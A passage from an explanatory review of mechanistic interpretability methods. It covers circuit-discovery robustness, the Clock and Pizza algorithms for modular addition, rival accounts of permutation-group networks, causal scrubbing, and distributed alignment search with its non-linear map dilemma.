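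Mahale varied seven settings: the discovery method, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the rule for choosing the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis and the criteria for success in advance. One discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the size rule in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each yielded a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads through the network (sparse, moderate or distributed).

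If n(c) of the N circuits lead to claim c, the probability that two different circuits lead to different claims is

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

F was 73.2%. The most common claim, with 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The next, with 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. The metric was the most influential of the seven settings, but using the same one throughout reduced F only to 59.4%.

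The median pair of circuits shared 4% of all the edges that appear in either circuit. Much of this low overlap is due to the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contains every edge of a 10-edge one, the overlap is only 0.1%. By Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so the overlap in these pairs could not have exceeded 4%. The differences in size also mean that the two most common claims need not conflict as sharply as Mahale suggests, because a very small circuit might contain only the last steps before the output, while a large one might also include the earlier components that feed them.

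### How circuit size reversed the comparison

Mahale also generated sets of random circuits with the same sizes as the discovered ones and turned them into claims with the same program. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, the claims differed less often for discovered circuits (27.5% of pairs) than for random ones (42.3%). Over all pairs, including those of different sizes, the claims differed more often for discovered circuits (73.2%) than for random ones (67.7%). The table shows the results at each size.

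| Edges | Number of circuits | Discovered pairs that differ | Random pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-2 small has only 156 heads and MLPs, and 1,000 or more random edges touch all of them, so every random circuit of that size leads to the same claim, even when the circuits share almost no edges. This perfect agreement results from how the program describes circuits, so it is not evidence of reliability. About 45% of the random circuits are this large, which is enough to make the whole set look stable.

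Only about a fifth of the pairs contain circuits of the same size. The other four fifths dominate the pooled result, and Mahale's figures imply that in these pairs the claims differed about 85% of the time for discovered circuits and 74% for random ones. The random circuits matched the discovered ones in size, but pooling all the pairs still meant comparing small circuits with large ones. Controlling for size requires matching the circuits within each comparison as well as across the whole collection.

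The same-size average combines circuit sizes with different results. More than half of its pairs are pairs of 10-edge circuits, and at that size discovered circuits were clearly more consistent than random ones. Discovered circuits were more consistent at every size up to 200 edges. Above that, the claims are too coarse for a fair comparison, and between 500 and 2,000 edges the random circuits still look more stable, for the reason just given. Size does not explain all the disagreement among discovered circuits. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs.

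Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Mahale tested for this by comparing which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected from their accuracy alone (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means perfect agreement). Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable. However, the smallest ones were right only about 51% of the time, and guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so some of the low agreement may come from circuits that barely perform the task. A researcher would be unlikely to publish such a circuit as an explanation, even if every setting that produced it was defensible.

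The circuits that passed the size rule were also unevenly split among the four metrics. One metric accounted for 52% of them, because most of the circuits scored by the other three failed the rule. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale notes that the result could change in either direction in larger models. By August 2026, Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

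## Modular addition and permutation groups: rival algorithms for the same answers

Even a perfect circuit would not show which algorithm its parts carry out. To compare algorithms in detail, researchers often train very small networks on mathematical tasks, because they can list every input and write each candidate algorithm as a formula. For both modular addition and permutation composition, different teams studied nearly identical networks and reported different algorithms.

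Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Adding modulo 12 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to add unseen pairs correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

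Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency. At k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once in order, and at k = 14 they go round fourteen times. The network then combines the two points with the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

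sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each candidate answer c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the right answer.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2, because numbers close together on one frequency's circle are usually far apart on another's.

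Nanda and colleagues tested whether these five frequencies mattered by removing them from the logits one at a time. Each removal greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing any of the other 51 frequencies did not increase the loss, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

The other 51 frequencies are an easy control to beat because the network had put almost nothing into them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) instead uses random sets of frequencies, with 20 draws per network, on networks that add modulo 31. One of its networks needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of its accuracy, and another, trained with a different learning rule, needed 9.3. Random sets are a harder control here because only 15 frequencies exist for this modulus, so a random set of the same size will usually contain several useful ones. Neither control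 can show how the network combines the two numbers at each frequency, because a different algorithm that relied on the same frequencies would give the same results.

### Adding angles or averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such an algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The algorithm that adds angles, which they called the Clock, has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, as in cos(wa) cos(wb). Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information from one token by a weight that can depend on another. They fixed a transformer's attention weights at a constant value, so its attention layer could only add its inputs. The network still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

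Their proposed explanation, the Pizza algorithm, starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in brackets points in a direction halfway between a and b, and the factor in front depends on how far apart they are. The network still has to double the halfway angle to get the angle of the sum. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a layer that sets negative numbers to zero can easily compute absolute values. The two algorithms therefore produce different logits:

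Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas peak at the right answer, but the height of Pizza's peak depends on the distance between a and b. The table shows this for four sums modulo 12 at k = 1, where consecutive numbers are 30° apart on the circle.

| a and b | Sum | Clock's peak | Pizza's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
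| 2 and 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 1 lies at 30° and 7 lies at 210°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles and gets 240°, the position of 8. The Pizza algorithm averages the points (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5) and gets (0, 0), which leaves it no signal at this frequency. The points for 2 and 8 also average to (0, 0), although 2 and 8 sum to 10 rather than 8.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but the most nearly opposite pairs keep less than 3% of the signal at a given frequency. A Pizza network can still add every pair correctly by using several frequencies. The one Zhong and colleagues analysed used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For numbers that differ by 10, the Pizza factor is 0.03 at frequency 3 and 0.13 at frequency 44, but 0.93 at frequency 17. Since the network gets every answer right, a test that distinguishes the algorithms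 has to examine the strength of the logits or isolate individual frequencies.

### What the trained networks did

Zhong and colleagues compared the constant-attention network with a standard transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
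| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which starts by adding the embeddings, but generally not in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same distance between a and b, divided by its variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means the distance largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza formula.

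To calculate accuracy, Zhong and colleagues kept only the three circles that accounted for most of the variation in the embeddings. With a single circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on this distance.

They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's logits after isolating one circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The Clock formula would explain about 80% even in a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly, because the formulas differ only in the height of the peak. A researcher who had tried only the Clock might therefore have mistaken 75% for a good result. Nanda and colleagues had reported that sums of Clock terms explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits. That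 is more than Clock terms would explain in a pure Pizza network, so it is some evidence for the Clock, although nobody had a rival formula to compare it with at the time.

To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and standard attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly standard attention the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher proportion of standard attention. But width and attention did not fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, the researchers obtained a Pizza network with fully standard attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual width. One Clock network also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared.

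The Clock and Pizza are not the only possible algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms. Ruling out the Clock in a given network therefore does not show that it uses Pizza. Some networks also fell between the two, perhaps because they used the Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

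### One algorithm or two

Whether the Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends partly on how much detail belongs to an algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a scheme based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

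Each frequency in a network narrows down the candidates in a similar way, by giving high scores to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. Only the right answer gets a high score at every frequency. This works even for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The number of frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs followed this pattern.

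They compare the situation to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At this level of description, the Clock and Pizza algorithms make the same predictions, so the argument is compatible with everything Zhong and colleagues measured. But it is less informative, because it does not imply which pairs of numbers will produce a weak signal.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in practice. They start from the observation that the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

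cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts vary independently, the inputs preserve both points separately. Neither case produces the Clock's single point at the angle w(a + b).

They then downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs at one frequency. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs filled a disc, as averages of points on a circle do. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of the Pizza algorithm.

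This is good evidence that the Clock networks also begin largely by adding the two points. But the standard network must use something besides the disc to get the answer when the two points are opposite. All such pairs add to the centre, so the disc alone would give the network Pizza's weakness, and Zhong and colleagues found no such weakness in its accuracy, even with isolated circles. The network may use a second term that depends directly on a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in a few neurons of networks with standard attention.

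Their comparisons across hundreds of newly trained networks are similarly mixed. They measured the distance between distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. For the location of each neuron's strongest response, the distance between networks with constant and standard attention was 0.03, compared with at least 0.17 between either of these and an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between the two kinds of attention network was 0.78. They label this a "very strong difference" in their table, but in the text they describe the two kinds as very close on all metrics. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared first step than for a shared algorithm.

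Later papers have not settled on one description. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the solution in two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies, which is compatible with both formulas. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), on modular multiplication, cites McCracken and colleagues but still presents the Clock and Pizza as two algorithms.

### Two accounts of composing permutations

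A permutation rearranges objects, and composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that learns to compose them has 14,400 possible ordered pairs as inputs. These permutations form a group, meaning any two combine into another and each can be undone. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that small networks learn one general algorithm for any group, with the Clock as a special case. The algorithm uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the composed permutation. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the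 result by the matrix that undoes c and adding the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is right, because undoing c then leaves every object in place.

In the four-dimensional "standard" representation of five objects, this score equals the number of objects the candidate puts in the right position, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, an answer with two objects swapped scores 2, and one with every object misplaced scores −1. A second representation adds or subtracts a fixed amount, depending on whether the candidate differs from the right answer by an even or odd number of swaps. These two scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed. Replacing the logits with these scores reduced the loss by 70%.

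Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to "completely different conclusions". They found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and that all the permutations in a given coset shared the same value. One such coset is the set of 24 permutations that move the object in position 5 to position 1.

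A neuron can help to detect whether the composed permutation belongs to this set. The first permutation moves the object from position 5 to some position k, and the second moves the object in some position m to position 1. The composed permutation moves the object from 5 to 1 exactly when k = m. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that adds two values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
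| Value for k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If k = m, the values cancel. If k = 4 and m = 2, they add up to 4 and the neuron is active. If k = 2 and m = 4, they add up to −4, which the layer sets to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Such neurons rule out possible moves. There are 25 moves, one for each combination of a starting and a final position, and knowing which are ruled out identifies the permutation.

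The good fit to the logits doesn't show which of these accounts is correct. If the coset neurons worked as perfect switches, each subtracting one point from every candidate that makes a move the neuron has ruled out, a candidate would lose one point for each misplaced object. The right answer would score 0, an answer with two objects swapped −2, and one with every object misplaced −5. These are the scores from the standard representation minus 4, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the output probabilities.

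The accounts differ more in what they imply about the network's weights. Chughtai and colleagues' account implies that the values a neuron receives should be weighted sums of the entries of one representation's matrices, while Stander and colleagues' implies that those values should be constant on cosets. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, and all of them had both properties.

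### A third account, and accuracy bounds as a test

Wu and colleagues explained why the two properties occur together. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, much as rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. The value a neuron receives from a permutation is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed direction after the permutation's matrix has moved it. The vector can end up in only five places, so the value is constant on cosets. Because the matrix moves the vector by multiplying it, the value is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. They proved that any function with both properties has this form.

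Their account also describes how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for each pair of vectors, and all the neurons measure along the same direction. The earlier accounts had left this open. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how a layer that adds its inputs and discards negative values could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not determined how large the neurons' values should be on each coset.

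Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard representation, although both are four-dimensional. The number of neurons each one requires accounts for this difference. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the sign-standard, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Ranking all the representations by the size of this set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them. Since Wu and colleagues already had these data, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

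For a more demanding test, they used each account to prove a lower limit on a network's accuracy. Their program takes the network's weights and an explanation, then works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates a margin by which the right answer is sure to beat every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the real network's logits could reduce this margin.
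4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin is 3 and the real logits can reduce it by at most 1, the real network must get that input right. If they could reduce it by 4, the program cannot determine whether the network gets it right. A false explanation cannot raise the bound above the network's true accuracy, because the program checks the idealised network against the actual weights.

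Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives its exact accuracy, so a useful explanation has to give a good bound with less computation. If the account by Wu and colleagues is right, a candidate answer's score depends only on its difference from the correct answer. The idealised network then behaves the same way on every input, so checking one input is enough. The table gives averages over the 100 networks.

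| Method | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either. The average of 50.4% for their own account combines bounds close to 100% for about half of the networks with bounds of 0% for the others, so they claim to understand only about half of them. They found that many of the networks with poor bounds departed from the account because the direction differed between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the 55 networks without these problems, the average bound was 91.7%.

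A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation. To build the coset bound, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about whatever the coset account leaves unspecified, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The coset account correctly described the values the neurons receive, yet its bound was 0%. A high bound is stronger evidence for an explanation, because the shortcut works only if the weights have the structure it relies on. The test showed that both earlier accounts lacked details needed to explain the networks' accuracy, but it did not show that either was false.

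### Causal scrubbing

Stander and colleagues also tested their coset account by intervening on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network in which the account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. An intervention can therefore give little support to an explanation even when the result matches its prediction, though a result that contradicts the prediction can still refute it.

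Causal scrubbing, a general test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, can have the same problem. The researcher first specifies which variable each part of the network computes. Two inputs are interchangeable at a given part if they give the variable there the same value. If a group of neurons computes the sum modulo 12, for example, their activations on 4 + 4 should be as good as their activations on 1 + 7. The researcher swaps in activations from randomly chosen interchangeable inputs, working back from the output, and uses arbitrary inputs for any part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The hypothesis passes if the network performs about as well as before. (An interchange intervention, by contrast, can change the value of the variable to see whether the output changes to match.)

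The test depends only on which inputs a hypothesis treats as interchangeable. "These neurons store the sum modulo 12" and "these neurons store the angle 30° × (a + b)" group the inputs identically, so they lead to the same swaps and score, even though the first might describe a table of memorised sums and the second a Clock.

Swapping too much also makes the test uninformative. Suppose all the information about the two numbers passes through one layer, and a researcher replaces that entire layer's activations on 4 + 4 with those from 1 + 7. The network will output its answer to 1 + 7, which is 8 for any algorithm that adds correctly. To distinguish the Clock from Pizza, the researcher should replace only the activations of the neurons for one frequency. At k = 1, the swap would make no difference in a Clock network, but in a Pizza network it would remove that frequency's contribution to the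 logit of 8. Other frequencies might still produce the right answer, so the logit is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

A hypothesis can also pass because it allows very few swaps. The coset account implies that a neuron receives the same value from all 24 permutations in a coset, so researchers can swap these permutations and check whether the output changes. The standard representation assigns a different matrix to each of the 120 permutations. If the hypothesis is only that the embeddings store this matrix, it doesn't allow any two permutations to be swapped at the embeddings, so swapping cannot refute this part of the hypothesis.

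### Addition in language models

Researchers have proposed at least three mechanisms for ordinary addition in large language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a rough rule, such as raising the scores of certain answers when the result lies in a particular range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds a version of the Clock in GPT-J. The model represents each number as a point on a helix, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 form the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel pathways, one of which estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5. These accounts could partly describe the same neurons, because a neuron that raises the scores of all sums ending in 5 applies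 a simple rule, forms part of a wave with period 10, and would be useful in a pathway for the last digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups by frequency, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that the model uses them for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output could help distinguish a wave from an isolated rule. If the neuron contributes a full wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5, the reversal should make it raise the scores of sums ending in 0, whereas reversing a rule about 5 should only lower the scores of sums ending in 5.

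## Aligning candidate algorithms with networks: Alpaca's price comparison and untrained models

Researchers cannot compare a candidate algorithm with a large language model on every possible input, as they can with the small networks that learn modular addition. But they can test whether some part of the model's activations plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. This requires an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to variables. Researchers don't know the map in advance, so they use a computer to search for it, and a flexible enough search may succeed even if the network doesn't use the algorithm.

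In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used such a search to compare four algorithms in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's price fell between two bounds, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and then gave the price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time when the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. It made more mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger, so the researchers left those cases out.

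| Candidate | Variable | Rule for saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | It is, and the price is also below the upper bound |
| Left and right boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | Both are true |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the two bounds | The price is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the bounds |
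| Bracket identity | The pair of bounds | The price lies between them |

All four candidates always give the right answer, so Alpaca's answers alone cannot distinguish them.

### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose it stores the variable as the sum of two neurons' activations and something unrelated as their difference. The activations are (3, 1) on one input and (5, 5) on another. To transfer only the variable from the second input to the first, a researcher has to change the sum from 4 to 10 and keep the difference at 2, which gives (6, 4). Copying either neuron's activation alone would change both the sum and the difference.

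Apart from a change of scale, describing two neurons by their sum and difference amounts to rotating the axes by 45°. Distributed alignment search, which several of the same researchers had introduced shortly before the Alpaca study, learns a suitable rotation from examples:

1. The researcher chooses a candidate algorithm, one of its variables, and a layer and token position in the network.
2. The researcher picks two inputs, the base and the source, and runs the candidate on the base with the variable set to its value on the source. The result is the target answer.
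3. The network processes both inputs. The program saves the activations at the chosen place and multiplies each set by a rotation matrix R.
4. The program replaces the first k of the base's rotated numbers with the source's, rotates back, and lets the network finish its run on the base.
5. It adjusts R to make the target answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
6. After many such pairs, the researcher fixes R and tests it on new ones.

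In symbols, the swap is

h′ = R⁻¹[m ∘ R h(source) + (1 − m) ∘ R h(base)],

where m is a list of k ones followed by zeros and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the original method, the researcher had to try different values of k. Wu and colleagues made the program learn it too, by starting with fractions in m and gradually forcing them to 0 or 1. For Alpaca, R has 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million entries. They trained it on 20,000 pairs and tested it on 1,000. When the search succeeded, each variable took up 5–10% of the rotated coordinates.

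### Scoring one pair of inputs

In one example, the base input has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source input has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is no for both inputs, but the candidate algorithms imply different answers after a swap.

| Variable taken from the source | Its value | Target answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | True | Yes, because 1.50 is below 7.50 |
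| Price is below the upper bound | False | No |
| Midpoint | 6.00 | No, because 1.50 is 4.50 away and the limit is 2.50 |
| Pair of bounds | 3.50 and 8.50 | No, because 1.50 is below 3.50 |

If Alpaca outputs yes after the first swap in the table, the pair counts as 1 towards the left boundary candidate's interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), and otherwise as 0. With 900 matches in 1,000 pairs, the IIA would be 0.90. To get this pair right, a map has to transfer the result of one comparison and leave the other unchanged. Copying everything from the source would fail, because the source's answer is no.

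The search learns a separate map for each of the four candidates, and each score measures how well the search could make Alpaca behave like that candidate. The scores therefore do not come from one fixed intervention for which the candidates make different predictions.

### Alpaca's scores and controls

Wu and colleagues searched seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each search three times and kept the best result. As a control, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

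| Candidate | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The random scores are higher for the last two candidates because their swaps change the target answer less often, so a network unaffected by the swap would be right more often. Learning the rotation raised scores above these baselines by 0.36 to 0.40 for the boundary candidates and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the others. The boundary candidates' high scores clustered first around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token.

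The researchers then tested whether the maps still worked on new kinds of prompts. They trained a left boundary map with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then applied it unchanged to bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Its IIA was 0.94 on the original bounds and 0.95 on the new ones. This helps to exclude a simpler explanation, that the map had found whether the price was above 5.49. A price of 4.00 is below the first lower bound but above the second, so a map that tracked a fixed number would have failed on many of the new pairs. Maps for both boundaries reached 0.83 when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

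As an untrained control, the researchers searched the first layer of a LLaMA model, the design Alpaca is based on, after giving it random weights. This model could not do the task at all, but the best IIA at each token ranged from 0 to 0.69. The top of that range is close to what the midpoint and bracket candidates scored in Alpaca, and always giving the most common answer would score 0.66. The search had found a way to make the model output "yes" or "no", and it could equally make it output "dog" or "give". On the new kinds of prompts, the untrained model's IIA fell to zero, as it did when the researchers applied the map to a second untrained model.

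These results are good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with the bounds and stores the outcome in a form that a rotation can isolate. They do not favour the left boundary candidate over the one with both boundaries, because the two are compatible and aligning two variables at once is harder than aligning one. The left boundary candidate is the same algorithm, except that it makes one of the comparisons as part of the final step.

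The evidence against the other two candidates is weaker than the gap in scores suggests. The bounds come before the price in the prompt, so Alpaca could have stored them, or their midpoint, at tokens that the search did not cover. A midpoint can also take many values, so it is probably harder to align than a true-or-false variable. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed search does not prove that a variable is absent, since the network might store it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

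### When the map can be any function

Researchers who suspect that a network stores variables in more complicated ways could search with more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when they do. They proved that if the map can be any one-to-one function, then some map gives an IIA of 100% for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

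- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

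They also proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition if we ignore the computer's rounding. The third condition can fail in some language models because certain tokens may never get the highest score.

The proof works by turning the map into an enormous lookup table. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, let the base be 3 + 4 + 5 and the source be 1 + 1 + 9. Since every input has its own activations, the map can encode the whole input in each of its coordinates. After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. This mixture never arises when the network runs normally, so the map can convert it back into any activations.

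If the candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers first, the target is 2 + 5 = 7, and the map converts the mixture into activations that make the network output 7. If a rival algorithm adds the last two first, the target is 3 + 10 = 13, and a different map converts the mixture into activations that produce 13. Both algorithms get a perfect score because the map determines the result of each swap, not the network. There are always enough activations for this to work, because the set of mixtures is countable and the set of activations that produce a given output is uncountable.

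### Perfect scores in untrained models

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are flexible one-to-one functions that can be trained in the same way.

Their first task gave a small three-layer network two pairs of items. The right answer was yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. With rotations, this candidate's IIA dropped substantially in the third layer of the trained network, which suggested that the separate comparisons were available only in earlier layers. With the flexible maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer suggested where the comparisons were available. When the researchers aligned the same candidate with an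 untrained network, the most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80%.

The flexible maps failed with one candidate algorithm, which copies the first item into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for the trained network. Further experiments suggested that the reversible networks were too small to represent that map.

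The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model must name the person who receives something. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the giver is the second person named, so the algorithm outputs "Juana". Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm with Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They got an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size when they used flexible maps at the middle layer. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their IIA was lower after training than before.

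They also followed the largest model through training. It began to perform the task only after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start. Simpler flexible maps reached that level later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's accuracy.

An untrained model does not meet the theorem's last condition, so these results go beyond what the theorem proves. A perfect score from a sufficiently flexible map is no evidence that a model uses the algorithm. Researchers ran into the same problem with large probes, which can learn a task that the network has not learned. Restricting the search to linear maps avoids much of this problem but misses any variable that the network stores non-linearly.

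Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are tempted to trust linear maps because the maps' scores follow the model's progress, but admit they cannot justify this formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, as in Alpaca, which suggests that even linear maps can contribute to the answer.

### New inputs and the case for restricted maps

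The theorem concerns maps built with complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. It does not guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Their own maps worked on new sentences with names seen in training, but the IIA was low on sentences with unseen names. A test set drawn in the same way as the training set would therefore not have revealed this problem. The untrained LLaMA model failed in the same way on new kinds of prompts.

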